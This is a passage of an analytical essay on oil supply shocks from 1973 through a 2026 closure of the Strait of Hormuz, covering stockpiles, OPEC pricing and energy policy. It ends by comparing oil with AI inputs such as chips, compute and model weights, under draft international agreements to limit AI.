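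The higher price still mattered because these projects cost far more than expected. The Alaskan pipeline cost about $8 billion, compared with a 1969 estimate of $900 million. To earn 10 percent a year on $8 billion while moving 1.5 million barrels a day, its owners would have to charge about $1.50 a barrel. That was half the prewar price of Saudi crude, and it would not cover the cost of wells or tankers. At the old price, companies might have finished the fields they had started, but they would have had much less reason to look for smaller, more expensive ones.

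Many of those smaller fields were in developing countries. The economist Dermot Gately reports in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (1986) that Brazil, Egypt, India, Malaysia and Oman doubled their output between 1979 and 1985, to a total of 3 million barrels a day. He attributes the growth in production outside OPEC after 1980 to exploration encouraged by the price increases of the 1970s. In the United States, however, new oil only made up for falling output elsewhere in the country. American production in 1985 was 7 percent below its 1970 peak, and without Alaska it would have been 25 percent below.

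### Nuclear power in France

France had little oil of its own and no cheap coal. In 1973 it imported 77.5 percent of its energy (Vendryes, *Observations from France*). Oil generated 38.7 percent of its electricity and nuclear power 8 percent (Hawk and Schipper, 1989, *The Role of Oil in Electricity Generation in Five European Countries*).

In March 1974 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), would order about 13 gigawatts of nuclear reactors within two years, roughly the output of 13 large reactors. Like the Alaskan pipeline, the programme had begun before the embargo. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) shows that French officials and engineers had already agreed on a large expansion. EDF had ordered six reactors of an American design between 1970 and 1973.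 The oil crisis made their plan a national priority and much bigger.

France then built reactors faster than any other country had. The first 34 took about 66 months each, and the average for the whole programme was 76 months, compared with 108 months for a large sample of American reactors. EDF ordered reactors in batches of one design and saved improvements for the next batch. According to Works in Progress, parliament also had little say over nuclear policy, and towns with reactors collected large taxes from them. The number of operating reactors rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s. By 1985 nuclear power provided 65 percent of French electricity, according to EDF's *Nuclear and fossil generation 1985* (1986).

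Grubler estimates that the programme cost about $330 billion in 2008 dollars up to 2000, including research, fuel and operation. After inflation, a kilowatt of capacity cost about 3.5 times as much to build for the last reactors as for the first. He blames this mainly on larger and more complicated designs. Works in Progress reports that the cost roughly doubled, while American costs rose fourfold.

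France also built too many reactors. In 1973 planners expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985, but it used only about 300. EDF's debts grew to nearly twice its annual sales by the early 1980s, and the government reduced new orders to one reactor a year from 1984. EDF exported some of the surplus and encouraged people to heat their homes with electricity. This was partly bad luck, since the planners could not have known that high energy prices and slow growth would hold back demand for so long. But a country takes a bigger risk on its forecast by ordering dozens of reactors at once than by ordering them gradually.

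Reactors had cut oil's share of French electricity to less than 6 percent by 1986. But power stations had used only about 11 percent of France's oil in 1973, so replacing all the oil-fired plants could not have saved more than that. Reactors could also replace oil in home heating, but not in cars and trucks. Grubler points out that in 2007 France used 1.5 tons of oil per person, more than the 1.3 tons used in Italy, which had no working nuclear plants.

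### The return to coal

Other countries went back to coal. Joel Darmstadter argues in Resources that the oil shock gave the American coal industry a reprieve by effectively ending oil's role in power generation. In West Germany, coal already provided 60 percent of electricity in 1973 and oil only 14 percent, but coal mining had been declining for years because imported fuel was cheaper.

In 1974 the West German government barred power companies from burning more heavy fuel oil than they had in 1973, and it required special permission for new oil-fired plants. When Hawk and Schipper wrote, it had approved none since 1975. In a 1977 contract, power companies agreed to buy an average of 33 million tons of German hard coal a year for ten years. The government paid them much of the difference between the price of German coal and that of imported coal or oil, using a tax that added 4 to 5 percent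 to electricity bills.

These payments worked like an insurance premium, and they rose when oil became cheap. Before 1986 the government only had to cover the difference in price between German and foreign coal. After the price of oil collapsed, German coal also cost more than oil, and the government had to cover that difference too.

Hawk and Schipper studied France, West Germany, Italy, Sweden, and England and Wales. Total oil use in the five countries fell by about a quarter between 1973 and 1986, and power stations accounted for nearly a third of the fall. Oil's share of electricity generation dropped to between 1.5 and 5.6 percent in four of them, but was 39.4 percent in Italy. Italy had little coal, its powerful refining industry had fuel oil to sell, and public opposition blocked new reactors.

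Most of the old oil-fired plants were still standing, and power companies ran them mainly when electricity demand was highest. If the five countries had used these plants fully, their total oil demand would have risen by 25 percent, or nearly 2 million barrels a day. The plants were a useful backup if coal or nuclear power failed. But they also made the oil savings partly reversible, which gave oil producers a reason to want low prices.

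### The $7 minimum price

Anyone who invested in Alaskan or North Sea oil had to worry that the price would fall again. Oil from the Persian Gulf cost very little to produce, so Gulf governments could cut the price until the new fields lost money, wait for companies to stop investing, and then raise it again. Fear of this could keep companies from starting a project even if Gulf governments never did it.

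In January 1976 members of the International Energy Agency agreed on a "minimum safeguard price" of $7 a barrel. They promised not to let imported oil sell for less than that in their own markets, and could use an import tax, a quota or another approved measure to prevent it. If Gulf oil sold for $5, for example, a government could charge a $2 levy, so buyers would pay $7 for imported oil and domestic producers could charge the same. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, explained in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* that the $7 applied to oil loaded in the Persian Gulf, so oil landed in the United States would cost $8 to $8.50.

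The benefits were uneven. Countries with their own oil, such as Britain and the United States, would protect their producers. Countries such as Japan would give up cheap oil mainly to protect other countries' fields, although they would still gain if those fields kept the world price down later. Scowcroft reported that several members had difficulties with parts of the wider programme but accepted it because OPEC still controlled prices. Governments were slow to put the promise into practice. Hansard (1976), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that the energy secretary, Tony Benn, was still discussing the detailed arrangements in June.

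According to the IEA's official history, no member ever used the $7 minimum price or proposed using it. When members adopted it, oil cost well over $11 a barrel, so the price would have had to fall by more than a third to reach the floor. Oil then rose to more than $30. The agreement did not adjust the floor for inflation. American consumer prices rose by more than 90 percent between 1976 and 1986, so a floor that kept up with them would have reached about $13.50. Oil cost about $12 in July 1986, so the minimum price would have been needed then if it had kept its original value, though it was never needed at $7.

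By then the new fields needed less protection than their investors had feared. Once a company has paid for a platform or pipeline, it keeps pumping as long as the oil price covers running costs, which are much lower than construction costs. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, notes that production outside OPEC began to fall only in 1988, two years after the price collapse. A price floor matters most before a project is built, but investors might not have trusted this one, since Congress could have refused to carry it out.

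### What OPEC lost after 1973 and after 1979

In September 1973 OPEC's members produced 32.7 million barrels a day, about 56 percent of the world's oil. By 1985 their share was below 30 percent. In a comment published with Gately's paper, the economist James Griffin lists their quarterly output from 1980. The table gives rounded yearly averages, with September 1973 for comparison.

| Million barrels a day | All OPEC | Saudi Arabia | Other members |
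|---|---|---|---|
| September 1973 | 32.7 | 8.2 | 24.5 |
| 1980 | 27.5 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| 1981 | 22.8 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| 1982 | 18.8 | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| 1983 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| 1984 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 12.7 |
| 1985 | 16.0 | 3.2 | 12.7 |

OPEC lost very little market share in the first six years after the embargo. Demand for its oil dipped in 1974 and 1975 but recovered, and in 1979 OPEC was still producing about 30 million barrels a day. Production outside OPEC grew slowly until 1976. In 1977 the IEA's members set a goal of importing no more than 26 million barrels a day in 1985, and at first they doubted they were doing enough to reach it.

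The real price of oil doubled in 1979–80, after the Iranian revolution. Demand for OPEC's oil fell by about 12 million barrels a day between 1980 and 1985. According to Gately, world oil use fell by 5 to 7 million barrels a day over that period, so new production elsewhere must have caused roughly half of OPEC's loss.

Some of this was a delayed effect of the first price increase, and Gately's equations give a rough idea of how much. In France, oil use in any year depended partly on the price and partly on use in the year before, which had a weight of 0.75. A price increase therefore had a quarter of its eventual effect in the first year, and each later year added a quarter of what remained. By the end of 1979, the sixth year of high prices,

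1 − 0.75⁶ = 0.82,

so French buyers had already made 82 percent of their adjustment to the first increase. The same calculation gives 74 percent for West Germany and 86 percent for Britain. These are estimates from only about 30 years of data, but they suggest that the first increase cannot explain most of the fall in oil use after 1979. The second increase, the recession of 1980–82 and the end of American price controls probably explain more of it.

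New production is harder to attribute to one shock or the other. Alaska and the first North Sea fields were already under development before either shock. The embargo and the first price increase encouraged companies to explore more widely, and the second increase set off an investment boom, according to GlobalCapital's *A good sweating*. French reactors ordered in 1974 began operating just as the second shock hit.

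If the price had stayed at its 1978 level, OPEC would probably still have lost market share in the 1980s, but more slowly. Its members did themselves more harm by raising the price in 1979–80 than by raising it in 1973–74. Gately thinks they mistook the panic prices of 1979–80 for what buyers would pay in the long run.

### Saudi Arabia and the collapse of 1986

OPEC set production quotas from 1982 to keep the price up as demand fell, and Saudi Arabia became the "swing producer", adjusting its output to balance the market, according to Industriminne's *OPEC's fading market power*. Between 1981 and 1985, Saudi output fell by 6.6 million barrels a day and OPEC's total output by 6.8 million. Several other members also produced less, but Iran and Iraq offset most of those cuts by raising their output after the worst disruption of their war.

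Smaller members had little reason to obey their quotas. A country that sold an extra 100,000 barrels a day earned the full price on them and hardly affected the market, especially if Saudi Arabia cut its own output to make room. Morris Adelman, who also commented on Gately's paper, argued that the largest producer could not cheat this way without destroying the agreement, but could not let everyone else take advantage of it forever. By the third quarter of 1985, Saudi output had fallen to 2.5 million barrels a day, a quarter of its 1980 level.

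Late that year Saudi Arabia stopped defending the price. It began selling crude under "netback" contracts, which based the price on what refiners earned from their products and guaranteed them a margin. Refiners could then buy as much as they liked without risking a loss if the price fell. OPEC's output rose by about 4 million barrels a day between August 1985 and the middle of 1986, more than half of it from Saudi Arabia. The price fell from $32 a barrel to below $10, according to GlobalCapital.

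Robert Pindyck, another economist in the discussion of Gately's paper, doubted that the extra output alone could have had such a large effect. But the extra 4 million barrels a day was about 7 percent of world output. At a short-run price elasticity of −0.1, the price would have to fall by about half before buyers took that much more oil. The average price fell by close to that much, though prices at their lowest had fallen further. A low elasticity makes the price very sensitive to a surplus as well as to a shortage.

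Gately used a model of the oil market to show why Saudi Arabia accepted this. He grouped the country with Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and compared three prices for 1986. The income figures below are price multiplied by output.

| Price per barrel | Output of the four countries, million barrels a day | Their income per day | Year in which demand for OPEC's oil reaches 25 million barrels a day |
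|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | about 5.5 | $143 million | 1997 |
| $18 | 8 | $144 million | 1994 |
| $10 | 11 | $110 million | 1990 |

The four countries earned as much at $18 a barrel as at $26, and they would win back their market three years sooner. At $10 they lost money in the short run. The other OPEC members could not raise their output nearly as much, so any fall in price meant a loss for them. In August 1986 nearly all of them agreed to restrict production again. Griffin thought Saudi Arabia could hardly lose. If the low price pushed the others to keep to their quotas, Saudi Arabia could sell more oil at the old price. If they still exceeded their quotas, cheap oil would increase demand for its huge reserves.

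### Cheap Gulf oil and the return of dependence

Diversification reduced OPEC's share of oil production but not its share of the world's known reserves, which was about two-thirds in both 1973 and 1985. At 1985 rates of production, the reserves of the United States, Canada and the North Sea would last about 30 years, while those of most Gulf producers would last more than a century. Adelman estimated that OPEC could double its capacity to over 60 million barrels a day at a price of only about $5 a barrel.

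Gately expected producers outside OPEC to run short of oil, and thought the oil price might return to its 1985 level within one to five years. Adelman disagreed, because companies keep finding oil as long as exploration is profitable. In 1945 the United States had known reserves of 20 billion barrels. Over the next 40 years it produced 100 billion, not counting Alaska, and still had 16 billion left.

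Adelman was closer to the truth for the next decade. The oil analyst John Kemp writes that OPEC's output rose from 18.5 million barrels a day in 1986 to 29.5 million in 1997, but the real price hardly changed because production elsewhere held up better than expected. OPEC had regained most of its lost sales but still did not have the price it wanted. Prices began a sustained rise only in the early 2000s, when demand surged in China and the rest of East Asia and production outside OPEC declined.

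Cheap oil also weakened importers' reasons to avoid the Gulf. By the early 1990s IEA governments worried that their oil imports were growing again and that most of the increase came from the Middle East. Japan had cut the Middle East's share of its oil imports from about 80 percent in 1973 to less than 70 percent in the late 1980s, partly by buying from China and Indonesia. Then those countries needed more of their own oil, and China became a net importer in 1993. By the early 2020s Japan was buying more than 90 percent of its crude from the Middle East.

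## The Strait of Hormuz closure of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that tankers must use to leave the Persian Gulf. Before the war, more than 20 million barrels of oil a day went through it, about a fifth of what the world used, according to MarineLink's *Trump* (2026). Importers had spent fifty years preparing for a loss of Gulf oil, and the closure was the largest test of those preparations so far.

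### A blocked route

Iran's forces attacked tankers and laid mines, and most shipowners stayed away, so Iran did not have to stop every ship. Gulf producers then filled their storage tanks and had to close wells. By April their output was 14.4 million barrels a day below its prewar level, according to the May edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026).

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq wanted to sell their oil in 2026 but could not deliver it, whereas the Arab producers in 1973 had refused to sell. They were losing income every day, so they had good reason to help importers find a way around the blockage. But importers could gain nothing by offering them political concessions, as Japan had done in November 1973. Nor could the oil companies help by redirecting tankers, as they had for Rotterdam, if the tankers could not leave the Gulf.

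Some oil could go overland, through Saudi Arabia's pipeline to the Red Sea or the United Arab Emirates' pipeline to its coast outside the strait. Waters's *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out* reports that by October the Gulf producers were exporting 18.4 million barrels a day, including 11.8 million through the strait. About 6.6 million must therefore have taken other routes. The Red Sea route has its own chokepoint at its southern end, the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, where tankers risk attack by Yemen's Houthis, who are allies of Iran.

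Iran let ships from friendly states pass, much as the Arab producers had ranked their customers in 1973. The Arab producers had fixed their total output, so a full supply for France or Britain left less for neutral countries. In 2026, by contrast, each ship that Iran let through added oil to the world market, and a friendly country that received its Gulf oil did not have to bid for oil from elsewhere. Iran's exemptions therefore weakened its own blockade. Permission to pass also helped a country less than a high rank had in 1973, because it could not reopen a closed well or make a mined channel safe.

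The closure also cut off most of the world's spare capacity. In April Saudi Arabia pumped 7 million barrels a day, although the IEA thought it could sustain 12.1 million. That month the agency counted only 170,000 barrels a day of usable spare capacity across OPEC+, which includes OPEC and allies such as Russia. Importers had relied on Saudi Arabia to make up for losses elsewhere since the early 1970s, when American wells lost their spare capacity, but it could not do so this time because its own oil was stuck behind the strait.

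### The size of the loss

World oil output fell by 12.8 million barrels a day, or about 12 percent, between February and April, compared with about 7 percent in the worst month of the 1973–74 crisis. The IEA's monthly reports show a partial recovery in June, a setback in July and a stronger recovery in the autumn. The October price comes from Yicai's *国际能源署：全球石油供应逐步恢复 柴油供应仍紧张* (2026), a Chinese summary of the November report.

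| 2026 | World oil output, million barrels a day | Gulf oil exports, million barrels a day | Price of North Sea crude, per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 107.9 | about 24 | about $70 |
| May | 94.7 | 9.6 | about $110 at mid-month |
| June | 98.8 | 16.1 | $68 by early July |
| July | 101.5 | 15 | up to $105 |
| October | 105.4 | 18.4 | $136 at the start of the month |

The recovery in June followed a ceasefire between Iran and the United States. Washington temporarily lifted its restrictions on Iranian oil exports and helped protect other countries' tankers, and ships stuck in the Gulf hurried out. Fighting resumed on July 7 and 8. Iran then declared the strait closed because a vessel had taken an unapproved route, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Traffic Falls to Five-Week Low as Tensions Escalate* (2026). On one day in late August, only about 5 million barrels went through. *Hormuz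 Traffic Dips To Lowest Since May* (Tan, 2026) reports an average of ten commodity ships a day in early September.

By November 19 the IEA put the total loss of supply from the Gulf at 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic meters of natural gas, according to J News Network's *IEA says Hormuz crisis is the largest energy supply shock in history* (2026). The closure also held up Qatar's helium, which chipmakers need. The oil loss averages 10.6 million barrels a day over the 264 days since the attack. This is a gross figure, like the fall in Arab output in 1973, and the net loss was smaller because other countries pumped more. From March to September, world output averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

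The figures for April show roughly how the world coped with losing 12.8 million barrels of oil a day. Stocks fell by 117 million barrels that month, which covered 3.9 million barrels a day. Oil use in the second quarter was about 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Most of the remaining 4 million or so was probably oil that nobody had needed, because the IEA says the market was already in surplus when the war began. Governments had not planned this surplus, but it helped about as much as the stocks did. Importers had no such surplus in October 1973.

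### The release of 400 million barrels

On March 11, eleven days after the attack on Iran, the IEA's members agreed to make 400 million barrels available, by far their largest joint release. Members in Asia and Oceania were to start at once, and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of March, according to an IEA update (2026). The agency later listed contributions from 30 countries totaling 426 million barrels.

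| Contributor | Million barrels | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Crude from the government reserve |
| European members, including Turkey | 117.8 | About two-thirds refined products |
| Japan | 79.8 | 54.0 crude, 25.8 refined products |
| Canada | 23.6 | Extra crude production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | Not yet decided |
| Australia, Mexico and New Zealand | 10.3 | Products, extra production and some crude |

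This list would have eased Donald Hodel's worry in the 1980s that the United States would sell its oil while its allies kept theirs. The United States provided 40 percent and the other members provided the rest. Even France, which had refused to join the agency in 1974, promised 14.6 million barrels.

World output had fallen by more than 7 percent. The agency's treaty triggers oil sharing at a 7 percent loss, but the loss is measured in members' own supplies. In its March announcements, the agency mentioned only stocks and extra production, not sharing. This fits members' shift from sharing to stock releases by 1984. Sharing would also have done little about a blockade that raised the price for all importers.

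Members released the oil slowly. In mid-November they had yet to release 71 million barrels of the pledge and planned to make them available by the end of February 2027, according to Reuters' *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). If members had delivered everything else, they had released about 355 million barrels in eight months, or 1.4 million a day. Releases were only slightly faster in June, when OECD governments supplied an estimated 44 million barrels.

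Four hundred million barrels would replace a shortfall of 8 million barrels a day for 50 days, but it is only a seventh of the 2.8 billion barrels that the IEA counted as lost by mid-November. At the actual rate of release, the stocks covered at most about a sixth of the shortfall on average. The American reserve alone was built to supply more than 4 million barrels a day, so governments must have released oil slowly partly by choice. That was probably sensible, because in March nobody knew whether the strait would be closed for six weeks or a year, and a government that had sold everything by May would have had nothing left when the ceasefire failed in July.

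The elasticity formula gives a rough estimate of how much the release lowered the price of oil. The world uses about 100 million barrels a day. If the short-run price elasticity of demand is −0.1, an extra 1.4 million barrels a day makes the price about 13 percent lower than it would otherwise be. At an elasticity of −0.05, it would be about 25 percent lower. These are upper limits, since companies might have sold more of their own stocks if governments had released less. Still, a saving of 13 percent on a $120 barrel is valuable to a country that imports all its oil.

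In March the agency described the released oil as a buffer and wrote that the most important thing was to get ships moving through the strait again, with insurance and physical protection. The buffer is now smaller, and the United States could not repeat its contribution without using most of what remains in its reserve.

### Prices and the shortage of diesel

North Sea crude cost about $70 a barrel before the war. In April it averaged $120 and varied by almost $50, and it peaked that spring at $144, about 2.1 times the prewar price. In 1973–74 the price of oil rose to 3.9 times its earlier level after a much smaller loss of supply.

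The surplus and the stocks explain much of the difference. If oil users had absorbed the whole 12 percent loss in April, an elasticity of −0.1 would imply a price 3.6 times the prewar level, close to the increase of 1973–74. With the surplus but no stocks to draw on, the price would have been about 2.5 times the prewar level. Oil use actually fell by about 5 percent in the second quarter, which implies a price about 1.7 times the prewar level, and the average price in April was 1.7 times that level. The match is partly luck, because some users cut back only when they could not get fuel at all, and the price fell a long way before the quarter ended.

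The sudden fall in prices in June is harder to explain by supply alone. By early July North Sea crude cost $68 a barrel, slightly less than before the war, although world output in June was still more than 9 million barrels a day below its prewar level. According to the IEA's July report, 117 million more barrels were at sea at the end of June than a month earlier, and traders were already expecting a glut. Refineries were also processing about 6 million barrels a day less crude than a year earlier.

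This fall in price supports Morris Adelman's view that oil stayed expensive in 1974 because OPEC's governments raised their taxes and left oil unsold. In 2026 the Gulf producers wanted to sell as much as they could, and the price collapsed as soon as tankers began to move. It rose again when the fighting resumed, reaching $105 on July 23 and $136 in early October. World output was already recovering by October, but importers had been using up their stocks for months, and the IEA had warned in August that those stocks were shrinking fast.

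The price of crude also understates what drivers, airlines and factories had to pay. Gulf countries export refined fuel as well as crude, and their export refineries recovered more slowly than their oil fields. In June the Gulf's crude exports were back to nearly three-quarters of their February level, but its refined fuel exports were still below half. Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries made the shortage worse. By July exports of diesel from Russia, the Middle East and Asia were 1.3 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, a loss equal to about 20 percent of the world's seaborne diesel trade. The equivalent loss for jet fuel was 34 percent.

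Releasing crude does little to ease a diesel shortage unless refineries have spare capacity to process it, and the IEA reported in August that refineries elsewhere could not make up the difference. About 70 percent of the March pledge was crude, including all of the American contribution. European governments had promised mostly refined products, which turned out to be scarcer. The remaining 71 million barrels include 15 million of diesel, enough to cover July's loss of diesel exports for less than 12 days. In November European diesel still cost 77 percent more than before the war, while North Sea crude cost about a third more.

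Storing only crude was reasonable in 1975, because the danger was that exporters would refuse to sell crude, and refineries could turn the stored oil into whatever fuel was scarce. It is less reasonable if the same disruption can close both refineries and oil fields.

### Importers with stocks and importers without

Asian countries lost the most oil. Between February and April, China's seaborne crude imports fell by 3.6 million barrels a day, Japan's by 1.9 million, South Korea's by 1 million and India's by 760,000, according to the IEA's May report. Japan was as dependent on the Middle East as it had been in 1973, but this time it had large emergency stocks. The 79.8 million barrels it pledged would have replaced its lost imports for 42 days, and it had more in reserve.

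China, which is not a member of the IEA, may have done more to hold down the world price than the agency's release did. It bought 3.6 million barrels a day less, which left other importers more than twice as much oil as the agency's members released on an average day. It did this partly by running its refineries at lower rates and partly by using its own stocks, which fell by 41 million barrels in June alone. China bought less because oil was expensive and it had plenty in storage, but a large importer that cuts its purchases in a crisis helps the others just as much whatever its reasons.

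The Philippines and Vietnam had little oil in storage and no claim on IEA stocks. A country in this position has to pay the market price or use less. The Philippines also has only one oil refinery and imports most of its fuel already refined, so it was exposed to the diesel shortage and to other countries' restrictions on fuel exports. Releasing crude from storage in Texas or Japan lowers prices for Filipino drivers too, but only after a refinery has turned that crude into fuel and a seller has agreed to export it.

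The IEA's figures suggest that OECD countries drew more on their stocks, while the rest of the world cut its oil use somewhat more. In April, OECD countries' stocks on land dropped by 146 million barrels, while the stocks the agency could observe elsewhere fell by only 24 million. In May the agency expected second-quarter oil use to fall by 930,000 barrels a day in the OECD and by 1.5 million elsewhere. Countries outside the OECD use more oil in total, so their expected proportional fall was only a little greater, at about 2.6 percent compared with 2 percent. The actual fall in oil use was about twice as large as the agency had expected. The group outside the OECD includes oil exporters and China, which had ample stocks, so its average probably hides much deeper cuts in poor importing countries.

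This is a weakness in the system that importers built after 1973. It was designed by and for industrial countries, and it worked best for them. Their stocks also helped other countries by keeping the price lower, as the economics of stockpiles would predict, but that does little for a country that still cannot afford oil.

### Why the world economy held up better than in 1974

The world economy lost a larger share of its oil in 2026 than in 1974 but held up better, partly because it now needs far less oil for each dollar of output. North Sea crude cost about $50 more in April than before the war, or roughly $36 more in 2015 prices. A full year of that increase would have cost buyers about 1.5 percent of world output. The 1973–74 increase was about the same after inflation, roughly $40, but it cost buyers nearly 4 percent of world output.

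The price of oil also returned to normal within about four months in 2026, though only briefly, whereas it stayed high throughout 1974. A company that expects oil to be cheap again by the summer has less reason to close a plant than one that expects to pay four times the old price permanently.

| | 1973–74 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Producers cut output and refused to sell to some countries | Iran blocked the route that producers used |
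| Largest fall in world oil output | about 7% | about 12% |
| Highest price compared with before the crisis | 3.9 times | 2.1 times |
| Oil market beforehand | Tight, with almost no spare capacity outside the Middle East | In surplus |
| Joint release of emergency stocks | None | about 355 million barrels by mid-November |
| Price about nine months after the crisis began | Still close to its peak | About a third above its prewar level |

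The institutions created after 1973 were only part of the reason for this. The surplus before the war was good luck. If monetary policy caused part of the recession of 1974–75, as Barsky and Kilian argue, then oil did less harm in that period than the recession suggests. World growth is also a poor guide to what happened in countries like the Philippines, whose output is too small to affect the total much. The IEA found the deepest early cuts in petrochemicals, where plants ran short of raw materials, and in aviation, where the price of jet fuel nearly tripled.

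Lower oil use and emergency stocks still seem to deserve much of the credit. Lower oil use reduced the economic damage from any given price increase, while stocks, including those held by companies, limited the increase itself. Neither could have replaced the lost oil for long. If as little oil had passed through the strait all year as in April and May, importers would have had to cut their use much further once the surplus and the easily available stocks ran out.

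### The strait in December 2026

Oil exports have mostly recovered, though the war has not ended. The IEA reported in November that world supply had exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October. Many tankers now cross with their tracking signals switched off to make them harder to attack. The US military has escorted ships through southern lanes close to Oman for weeks, according to Inquisitr's *Strait of Hormuz tanker explodes after sea mine strike, Iran says* (2026). Preliminary tracking data put Gulf exports in November at more than 80 percent of their prewar level, slightly lower than in October (Pan, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*, 2026).

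Ships in the strait still face serious danger. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who control much of its navy, said that five tankers struck mines between November 30 and December 1. On December 3 they reported another explosion, which independent maritime agencies did not immediately confirm. The Guards said the five ships had broken Iranian rules, so Iran evidently still claims the right to decide who may pass. Talks with the United States are deadlocked, according to The Shipping Tribune's *Oil set for strongest weekly gain since October as Hormuz tensions persist*. Even so, Brent crude, the main international benchmark, cost only about $92 on December 4. Traders seem to believe that Iran can make passage dangerous and expensive but can no longer close the strait.

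Buyers and sellers have begun to plan for the next closure. The analyst Amrita Sen expects the state oil companies of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi to store more oil near their customers, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). Sellers now lose too when the route closes, whereas Arab producers had no reason to store oil this way in 1973, when importers' stocks would have weakened the producers' own cuts.

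If the risk to shipping persisted, the need for oil through the strait could fall from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million in 2035, according to an IEA scenario reported in Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The scenario is not a forecast, and the years after 1986 give some reason to doubt it, because importers that had turned away from Gulf oil while it was expensive came back when it was cheap. The IEA already expects a large surplus in 2027, which would make Gulf oil tempting again.

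## How the inputs to AI differ from oil

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have agreed to limit AI, and several of them impose trade sanctions on a member they accuse of secretly training a forbidden model. The accused country retaliates by withholding something their AI industries need. The harm depends on what it controls. China could withhold rare earths and other minerals, and the United States could withhold chips, rented computing power and AI models. The accused country could also be an ally of one of them, such as the Netherlands, which was a target of the 1973 embargo and is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

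### Enforcement in draft agreements

No agreement in force limits how capable an AI system the United States or China may build, so there is nothing yet to enforce. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

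One published proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a full draft treaty. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and they admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty. The draft would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. It would also require owners to keep AI chips in monitored facilities, except for groups with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

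The draft treaty would deny supplies mainly to countries that stay outside it. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chipmaking machines would need approval from the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

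A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

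The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, or even an inspection of a suspicious site. Either could still act alone, because the draft lets any member take protective actions if it has credible evidence. A dispute with one of the two strongest suppliers would therefore probably take place outside the council.

The draft also tries to rule out retaliation by having members promise not to answer protective actions with reprisals or sanctions. Read literally, this promise does not cover retaliation against the trade sanctions that come before protective actions, the stage at which a government would be most likely to cut off supplies. A government that has already broken the main promise also has little reason to keep this one.

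Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, groups the existing proposals by how they would handle violations. Some, like most other treaties, rely on sanctions or the Security Council. In others, members hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding a key. Finke assumes there will be no keys, and argues that great powers would then face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

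He may underestimate sanctions, which can be expensive for a country that trades a lot. But governments also have to be willing to impose them. In 1973, Britain put its own oil supply ahead of helping the Dutch. A country that depends on the accused country for chips or minerals might also protect its supply, by deciding that the evidence of a violation was not good enough.

### Oil and four inputs to AI

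AI developers need compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialized chips. They can buy these chips or rent them in someone else's data center. A user who only wants a finished model can pay a company for access over the internet or download an open-weight model. An open-weight model's trained parameters (weights) are public, so anyone can keep and run a copy.

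| | Who controls it | Is it used up? | Can buyers swap one seller's goods for another's? | Can a seller single out one buyer? | Time needed to replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Many states, with most of the reserves in the Gulf | Yes, at once | Almost always | Hardly, because companies reroute it | Weeks for another cargo, 4 to 10 years for most new fields |
| Rare earths and other minerals | Mainly China | Factories use it up, but the products last | Only within the same element | Yes, through licenses | Probably years |
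| Advanced chips and chipmaking machines | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | No, chips last a few years and machines longer | Partly | Yes for shipments, less easily for rented chips | Many years |
| Remote access to compute or models | Mainly American companies | There is nothing to store | Often, if another company offers a similar service | Yes, if it can identify its users | Days to months if someone else will sell, otherwise as long as for chips |
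| Published model weights | Nobody, after publication | No | Copies are identical | No | None for existing models |

The third column matters most for how quickly a cut-off does harm. Cars burn their fuel, so without new deliveries or stocks they stop within weeks. A data center keeps its chips, so a country that can no longer buy them cannot expand but can still run everything it already has. Remote access is the fastest to cut off, because the seller still has the chips and the model and can block the customer's access the same day.

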